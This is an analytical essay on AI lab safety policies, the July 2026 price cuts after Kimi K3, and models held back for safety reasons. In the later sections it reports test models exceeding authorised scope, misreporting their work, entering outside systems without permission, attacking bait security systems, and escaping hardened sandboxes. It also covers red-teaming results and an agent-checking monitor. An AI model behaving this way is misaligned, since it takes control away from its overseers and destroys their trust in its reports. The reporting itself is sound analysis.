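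*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, mentions another justification. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it, which might have misled the public about the risk.

This is a good argument against badly designed thresholds. But under conditional rules, OpenAI would benefit from rating a rival's model as dangerous and poorly safeguarded, and no outsider has to confirm either judgement.

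People also disagree about how much Anthropic changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the revision wrote that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee also acknowledged that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that a conditional promise could have been written as one from the start, and called the change "of course massive". The critic is right about the effect. A warning that a promise may change gives a company less freedom than a condition inside the promise, because the company has to revise the policy publicly before it can act differently.

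The broader objection is that each company can use another's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. Suppose two closed developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and an open-weight developer has safeguards rated 1. If the only rule were to stay above the weakest competitor, both closed developers could drop to 2 and truthfully say they were still safer than the open-weight developer. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but if one closed developer relaxes its safeguards, the other can count the added danger as part of the existing risk in its own calculation.

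The defence of these policies is most convincing when attackers can use the open model instead. It is weaker when they lack the hardware or skill to run it, or when the closed model is much better. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards at least allows competition to raise safety standards as well as lower them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a more basic problem, which is that OpenAI's standards for safeguards are too vague to commit it to much. OpenAI describes its list of possible safeguards as illustrative. If nobody outside the company knows exactly what it requires, it could do less without formally adjusting its requirements.

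### Revisions and use

Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February 2026, most recently on 8 July. According to its list of changes, none of these revisions altered the three commitments about competitors. In April, however, it added that it might pause even when none of those commitments applied. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Google's version dates from 17 April 2026.

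OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its promised rewrite of the framework by late November. It could keep, tighten or drop the adjustment clause. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was meanwhile applying tougher safeguards than before to the later stages of training.

None of the three companies is confirmed to have publicly invoked these provisions. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Kimi K2 doesn't count, because the company had rated gpt-oss below High and so had no High-level safeguards to relax. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others push ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 eight days later. Google could already have relied on a competitor's model in a release decision without having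 to tell anyone.

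## Kimi K3 and the price cuts of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, OpenAI cut the prices of two of its three GPT-5.6 models. The timing is weak evidence that K3 caused the cuts, because OpenAI made its deepest cut at the cheap end of its range, where K3 wasn't competing, and American companies had been offering lower prices since June. If open models did influence OpenAI, cheaper ones such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 are more likely to have done so than K3.

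### Three weeks in July

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after a limited preview. Its flagship model is Sol, its mid-range model is Terra, and its smallest and fastest model is Luna.

Moonshot began selling K3 on 16 July through its own apps and developer service. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) called this "not the bargain" people expected from a Chinese model. Moonshot conceded on its product site, Kimi (2026), that K3 still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overall.

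Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days. K3 was therefore a limited threat to OpenAI until other companies could host it.

Users could run Kimi K3 themselves from 27 July. The weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), and Moonshot recommends running them on at least 64 linked chips. OpenAI announced its price cuts on 30 July.

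The table uses the same mix of 80% input and 20% output tokens as before.

| Model | Weights | Price from (2026) | Input | Output | 80/20 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, Zhipu AI | open | before K3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic | closed | 30 June | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI | closed | 9 July | $1.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI | closed | 9 July | $2.50 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
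| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | closed | 9 July | $5.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | open from 27 July | 16 July | $3.00 | $15.00 | $5.40 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google | closed | 21 July | $1.50 | $7.50 | $2.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI | closed | 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI | closed | 30 July | $2.00 | $12.00 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google | closed | 13 August | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.35 |

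### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said it was passing on savings in running costs. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes using Sol, under human direction, to rewrite the low-level software that runs its models on chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Experiments that Sol designed and ran also made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

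Suppose these two savings were separate and applied fully to every model. The cost of a token would then fall to this share of its earlier level:

0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70

A 30% saving would cover Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80% cut. OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, but it had presumably made most of them before it set Luna's first price on 9 July. Running costs are unlikely to have fallen by 80% in three weeks, so OpenAI probably accepted a smaller margin on Luna or had charged too much at first.

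Some evidence suggests that Luna was overpriced. A participant in *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, noted that the new prices made Luna cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an older small model. Customers have little reason to buy a new budget model for routine work if the old one costs less, so OpenAI might have cut Luna's price even without outside competition.

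OpenAI's announcement didn't mention K3 or any other open model. The only competing model it named was Claude Fable 5, which is closed. OpenAI claimed that Luna did better than Fable 5 on a test of professional work and cost almost 99% less per task.

### The evidence for Chinese pressure

Several news reports connected the cuts to Chinese competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) said cheaper Chinese open-weight models were adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* said low-cost Chinese providers had "likely" played a role, but also noted that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* expected open models from both China and the United States to push prices down,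 a forecast about the market rather than an explanation of OpenAI's decision.

None of these reports quotes anyone at OpenAI saying that Chinese models caused the cuts. That explanation is a reasonable interpretation by outsiders. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) describes a price war that included Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as Chinese companies.

The syndicated report that NDTV published names GLM-5.2 as a source of pressure and doesn't mention K3. The prices fit this account much better than one based on pressure from K3. GLM-5.2 cost $2.00 on the 80/20 mix, the same as Luna before the cut. K3 cost $5.40, so a Luna customer who switched to it would have paid almost three times as much.

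After the cut, Luna cost a fifth as much as GLM-5.2. OpenAI didn't need to go that low to compete with GLM-5.2, but it may also have wanted to compete with DeepSeek. Taboga cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

OpenAI appears to have matched Terra's new price to that of a closed competitor. For prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, Google Cloud lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at $2 for input and $12 for output, the same as OpenAI now charges for Terra. This could be a coincidence, since companies like round numbers, but OpenAI must have known what Google charged.

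The price war also began before K3 went on sale, so K3 could not have caused it. On 15 June, the Chinese magazine Caixin reported that leading AI companies were considering price cuts. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) advertised Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and two days later a Caixin headline said that GPT-5.6 had started a price war among American models. Caixin's *OpenAI Announces Price Cuts of up to 80% for Some GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) lists both Caixin stories as related coverage. K3 could still have made OpenAI cut prices more in July than it otherwise would have.

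### Why Sol's price didn't move

OpenAI left Sol's price at $5 and $30, even though K3 was closer in quality to Sol than to Luna and cost 46% less than Sol on the 80/20 mix. If K3 had forced OpenAI to cut prices, Sol would have been the obvious model to start with.

The saving from switching to K3 was smaller than the difference in list prices, because K3 uses more tokens to finish a job. Taboga compares the cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad collection of benchmarks. K3 produced about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. The tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 they cost with Sol. K3 was also less than half as fast.

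OpenAI introduced a faster mode for Sol instead of lowering its price. The mode, released on the day of the price cuts, runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. It gave customers who needed quick answers another reason to stay, and OpenAI didn't have to charge everyone else less.

Other companies also cut prices mainly on their cheaper models that summer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. After the cuts, an input token for OpenAI's flagship model cost 25 times as much as one for its cheapest model, up from five times. Price pressure was probably strongest on routine work, such as sorting emails, because many models do it well enough. Both open models and closed ones, such as Google's Flash series, contributed to that pressure.

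Earlier in the year, OpenAI had raised its flagship price. It launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April at $5 and $30, roughly double the price of GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). DeepSeek released V4, an open-weight model, the same month. No statement or insider account connects the two launches, and doubling the price would have been a strange response if OpenAI had feared losing customers to V4.

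### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, five days after K3 went on sale. PPC Land reports that it cost less than the previous Flash model. Within weeks, Google temporarily halved the input price, and on 13 August it released Gemini 3.7 Flash at the same reduced rate. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms the prices of $0.75 and $3.75 and describes them as introductory. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) compares the price with 3.6 Flash's original price, not with any competitor's.

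Google's discount ends on 31 December, and PYMNTS reports that the price will double the next day. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not seem to have made a comparable round of cuts in October or November, so the next big change in their prices may be an increase.

Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. It had launched the model on 30 June at $2 and $10 and planned to charge $3 and $15 from 1 September. On 10 August, it added a note to the launch announcement making the lower price permanent.

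K3 explains this price decision better than it explains the others. At the planned price of $3 and $15, Anthropic would have charged as much for Sonnet 5, its mid-range model, as Moonshot charged for K3, its flagship. But Sonnet 5 would also have cost more than Terra, whose price OpenAI had cut to $2 and $12 eleven days earlier. Either competitor's price gave Anthropic good reason to keep the lower price for Sonnet 5.

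The saving for Anthropic's customers was also smaller than it looked. Willison pointed out that Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, which cost $5.40 on the 80/20 mix. If this applies to output as well as input, the fair comparison for Sonnet 5 is:

$3.60 × 1.3 = $4.68

So Sonnet 5 was 13% cheaper than Sonnet 4.6 for the same amount of text, not 33%. At the price Anthropic had planned for September, it would have been 30% more expensive.

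Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5 in late July, charging the same $5 and $25 as for Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A Caixin headline described Opus 5 as nearly as good as Fable 5 at half the price, but Anthropic had not cut the price of Opus.

Meta is not known to have made a comparable price cut that summer. Its bigger change was to sell a model without publishing the weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised 2026) that Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own apps and a developer service.

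Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for a low price. In their mathematical model, an established AI developer sells to a company that builds an application, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. The application company gradually learns how to get good results from the developer's AI, and some of that knowledge is useless with another AI. If this learning is valuable enough, the developer does best by charging little at first, so that the customer builds up experience and stays. OpenAI could have cut Luna's price for this reason before losing any customers to an open model. This is only a possible motive, because Xu and colleagues did not test their theory on market data.

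### Free access and safety checks

The day before the price cuts, OpenAI also offered 100,000 researchers free access to its most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a slower start, with plans to admit 10,000 people that summer and reach 100,000 by the end of 2027. Each approved researcher can invite four collaborators, who count towards the total. OpenAI said the benefits of advanced AI shouldn't go only to a few companies and well-funded laboratories.

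The release of K3's weights is unlikely to have prompted the programme. Researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris already had access when OpenAI announced the programme, and OpenAI could hardly have arranged this in the two days after the release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists free AI* attributes the offer to lower running costs, which explains how OpenAI could afford it but not why it chose to spend the money this way.

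There is no sign that the price cuts shortened safety testing. OpenAI had already been selling Luna and Terra for three weeks by the time of the cuts, and the savings it described came largely from the software and hardware that run the models. OpenAI checks the affiliations of applicants to its academic programme and asks how they plan to use the models, which is more than it asks of ordinary free users.

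One consequence concerns safety. According to the forum announcement, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.4 with Luna in Auto-review, a feature that checks what an AI agent is about to do and blocks many high-risk actions. OpenAI expected these checks to cost about a tenth as much as before. The lower cost could lead more people to use Auto-review, but this makes agents safer only if Luna spots dangerous actions about as well as GPT-5.4 did.

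### Open weights without a discount

In July 2026, open models were not always cheaper than closed ones, though people often equate "open" with "cheap" because R1 was both. Moonshot priced K3 the same as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50% higher than Sonnet 5, and kept that price after publishing the weights. Luna remained closed and became much cheaper than GLM-5.2, an open model.

Open weights lower prices when hosting companies undercut one another, but the companies hosting K3 mostly didn't. Artificial Analysis listed Moonshot's own service, Baseten and Databricks as the joint cheapest of seven hosts, all at $2.31 per million tokens. This is lower than $5.40 because it is based on a different mix of tokens, apparently one in which much of the input is repeated text. Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal input price for text its system has recently processed.

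Moonshot's earlier model, K2.6, attracted more price competition. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, a price-comparison page, lists 22 hosts, 11 of which charge less than Moonshot, the cheapest by 22%. K3 is harder to undercut because a host needs so many chips and Moonshot's licence requires larger hosts to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot could use those agreements to protect its price, though their terms aren't public.

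More hosts joined later. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 11 in late 2026, including Amazon. By then Moonshot had released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How customers respond to prices

Closed developers have reason to watch open models' prices, because some customers switch between the two. Björkegren reports a finding by Demirer and colleagues that open models' share of one marketplace rises and falls with their price and capabilities relative to closed models. This is evidence that open and closed models compete for the same customers, but it doesn't show that closed developers cut their prices in response.

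Taboga's estimates for the marketplace OpenRouter show when the biggest shift took place. The table gives the number of tokens customers used in one week. The American figures cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Four American developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
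| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four companies' share barely changed in the year after R1, then fell by 39 percentage points in six months. K3 had been on sale for four days when the last week measured began, so earlier models must have caused nearly all of the fall. OpenAI therefore had reason to worry about cheap competitors well before K3 appeared.

Customers still used almost three times as many tokens from the four companies' models in July as in January, while use of all other models grew nearly sixteenfold. Much of the use of those other models may have been for work that nobody would have paid a closed developer to do. OpenRouter customers can also switch models unusually easily, and they make up only a small part of the market.

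Many customers stay with closed models even though open models are much cheaper. Taboga summarises Nagle and Yue's data from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90% as well. Nagle and Yue estimated that better use of open models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year.

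Large savings can still persuade a customer to switch. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Closed developers that hear of such cases may cut prices before many more customers leave.

### What investors expected

Taboga also compares how financial markets reacted to R1 and K3. He measures the change in prices from the close on 24 January 2025 to the close on 27 January for R1, and from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July for K3. The table shows some of his results.

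| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, large American companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100, mostly technology companies | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | | −35.1% |
| MiniMax, another Chinese developer | | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | | −1.8% |

The broad market fell by about the same amount after K3 as after R1, but different companies suffered most. Taboga argues that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, while K3 showed them that another company could supply a strong model at existing prices. Zhipu AI had the most to lose because it had the best-rated open model before K3 and lacked the large customer base of an American competitor.

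These figures don't isolate the effect of either model. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are especially unreliable because they come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people may be trading. Still, before anyone could download K3, Zhipu AI had fallen 35% and OpenAI 5%, which suggests that investors saw K3 mainly as a problem for other Chinese developers.

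Björkegren studied whether investors react differently to open and closed models in general. He tracked yields on long-term US government bonds from 15 trading days before each of 47 releases to 15 days after, using a regression to separate the effects of releases that fell close together. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. He is more confident that yields respond differently to the two kinds of release than that they rise after open ones.

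He found no meaningful difference between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open models. The licence mattered more than a model's strength or origin. One explanation he considers is that open models encourage companies to borrow money for their own AI projects. But the open models in his sample were usually also cheap, so he can't tell whether investors were reacting to the published weights or the low prices. K3 would have been a useful test because it was open and expensive, but his data end in 2025.

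## Models held back in 2026 despite close open rivals

OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in July 2026, but that summer it kept new models from most customers for weeks at a time. Anthropic had been restricting access to its strongest model since April. By the main estimates, the best open-weight models were then only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. These delays suggest that close open rivals do not always push closed developers to release faster.

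| Model | Expected public release | What happened | Reason given | Who could use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | no known date | limited release from April | it can exploit the security flaws it finds | selected companies |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI | within weeks of 26 June | general release on 9 July | request from the US government | a few "trusted partners" |
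| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | no known date | staged release from 3 September | hacking ability | selected organisations first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI | October | no public release | it didn't reliably stay within its authorised task | no known outside users |

### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic still limited Mythos to selected companies in August, MacRumors (2026) reported, because the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them. Apple, one of these companies, had restricted submissions to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report bugs, because AI models were finding so many. If Apple couldn't keep up, smaller companies would probably have struggled more after a public release. Other customers could buy Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic was selling by June. There is no sign that Anthropic has since released Mythos Preview to the public. In November it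 paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. According to Caixin's *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6 降价开启美国大模型价格战* (2026), OpenAI expected to open all three versions to everyone in the coming weeks, and it did so 13 days later. OpenAI could compete on price immediately by advertising low prices in the announcement, but it could not compete on launch date because it was withholding the models from nearly all potential customers.

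On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had Critical hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It had stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

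In the tests behind the rating, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in that test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

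The delay also gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. OpenAI also set very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, so they measure the models' own behaviour. But OpenAI was still carrying out a new round of red teaming on 1 September, two days before it launched Astra.

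The first customers were organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get the model "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. The delay for everything else was short, as the launch came less than four weeks after the warning of 7 August. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

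OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), but dropped the plan in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on the planned October launch date.

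*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists paying subscribers, educational users and developers among those who got GPT-6.2 Astra on the first day. Free ChatGPT users were not on that list or the one for GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, in January 2025, three days after R1 came out, OpenAI promised free users o3-mini.

According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for hacking and was OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters because of these ratings. It was evidently willing to sell a very capable model once it was satisfied with the safeguards. Its stated objection to GPT-6.1 had been the model's behavior.

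A series of incidents in which test versions of AI models got into outside systems without permission led to the pauses in training. OpenAI paused again in September and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

During those days OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before it restarted the training without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its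 production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

### How far behind the open models were

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and measured the time since the leading model had last scored no higher.

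The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of its data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous standard for the open model. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

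The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 three days later. K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5, released in August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their strongest models, and the index includes only models with enough public results. Restricting access can therefore shorten the measured lag even if open models haven't improved.

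Hacking ability was the reason for holding back Mythos Preview and part of the reason for delaying Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models were similar in this ability to closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two ends of this range come from different tests.

AISI found the four-month lag on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Some need only general technical skill, and others need more than ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at every task. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

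The lag of almost seven months comes from AISI's simulated networks, in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers this the weaker comparison because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so getting through one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

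The open models were cheaper to run. One full attempt at a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, so open models were catching up. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on Zhipu AI's newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so this needn't mean the gap had widened again.

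Zhipu AI's own figures were more flattering. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but came behind both on ExploitBench. Developers usually have more freedom than outside testers to choose favourable conditions, so I would rely more on the independent estimates. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but was well below the strongest American closed models.

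AISI warned against adding four to seven months to April to predict that an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had ever measured. Its results don't show when open models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 arrived in August. If Epoch AI counted back from that date, the model was level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

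### Whether open rivals affected the decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention open-weight competitors in their reasons for holding these models back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names no competitors at all. These omissions are only weak evidence that rivals played no part, since a company that shortened a delay to keep up with a competitor would be unlikely to admit it in a document about safety.

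An insider's account supports the stated reasons. The source told Axios that one of the summer's incidents had started a broader change in how AI laboratories thought about building more powerful models safely. The same article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every and is outside the laboratories, as saying researchers were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had first thought.

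The delay of GPT-5.6 is the easiest to explain, because the government asked for it. The government probably wouldn't have asked the same of an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones. The government could therefore slow down OpenAI while a downloadable competitor stayed on the market. OpenAI's agreement shows that it considered a two-week delay acceptable, but it might not have accepted one of six months.

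The size of GPT-6 Astra's lead better explains why OpenAI held it back. Zhipu AI reported that its GLM-5.3 scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, and Astra scored far above Sol. No open model offered Astra's abilities, so OpenAI risked losing few customers to one by waiting. If an equally dangerous open model had been available, OpenAI could have considered the clause in its safety rules that takes competitors' releases into account.

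OpenAI also had cheaper models to sell in the meantime. While preparing Astra in August, it was selling GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna at reduced prices. It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna about a week before the news that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Sol kept its predecessor's price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. On the 80/20 mix, that is $3.60 per million tokens, a third less than the $5.40 that Moonshot AI charged for Kimi K3. GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40, costs $14.40 on the same mix.

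OpenAI's Sol already served the price-conscious customers most likely to choose an open model. Delaying Astra mostly affected customers willing to pay several times as much, whose main alternative was Anthropic's Fable. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Bloomberg described a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic and noted that Anthropic was about to list its shares. If competition influenced the release date, the pressure more likely came from a closed rival than from an open one.

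Anthropic's restriction on Mythos is harder to explain by the company's other products, because the restriction has lasted much longer. Customers could use Fable, a strong alternative, but Anthropic presumably still gave up some revenue. Its stated reason was that Mythos could exploit the flaws it found. That fits a long restriction, because a few weeks of testing wouldn't remove the danger.

Open rivals may still have shortened some of these delays. OpenAI restarted a large training run within weeks and replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 in less than two months, and it might have taken longer over both without a competitor close behind. No company statement or insider account confirms this, and competition with Anthropic would have had the same effect. The delays show that a close open rival does not always bring a release forward, but not how long OpenAI and Anthropic would have waited without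 one.

### The objection that a pause lets open models catch up

Axios wrote in August that some American laboratories were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese ones were "forging ahead" and making their open models better at hacking. One objection to pausing is therefore that if OpenAI stops for a month and Zhipu AI doesn't, OpenAI's lead shrinks, and people can soon download a model with similar abilities and use it unmonitored. Anthropic made a more general version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

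The size of the effect depends on the length of the pause. Suppose a closed developer leads by 120 days, everyone progresses at the same speed, and the developer then stops completely for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September. Its lead falls to:

120 − 14 − 11 = 95 days

This is a noticeable loss, but the developer is still about three months ahead. On the same assumptions, a four-month pause would use up the whole lead. OpenAI's actual loss from these two pauses was probably smaller, because it stopped only part of its training in the summer and continued some smaller work under tighter controls. But it held back the large run for longer, which could have delayed future versions more.

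A developer can delay a release without pausing training. While Anthropic limits Mythos to selected companies, it can keep using the model and building on it, so its lead is larger than the public sees.

Restricting access to a model may even slow competitors down, because they can't easily collect its answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that Chinese developers partly make up for their shortage of chips by distilling stronger models, and that this could bring them to within a few months of the American frontier. Restricted access would slow competitors much less in the case of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI planned to offer to any paying developer within days of its first release.

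Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it isn't a neutral judge of this. It also has a reason to keep its pauses short, because it has argued that the lead is worth protecting. In a paper comparing two possible futures for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies now mainly have to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power.

Amodei's proposals are meant to address the problem without requiring one company to stop alone. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he rejected a ban on open-weight models in July and called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In September he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI also said it would make sense to pace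 development.

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would remove their fear of losing ground to each other, but it wouldn't bind Moonshot AI or Zhipu AI. American testing rules couldn't easily stop a company in China from publishing weights either. Chip controls are therefore central to Amodei's argument, and Anthropic's statement describes them as a way to hamper the training of models beyond the reach of US law. But if Chinese developers get enough chips or need fewer of them, a slowdown would put American companies at a greater disadvantage.

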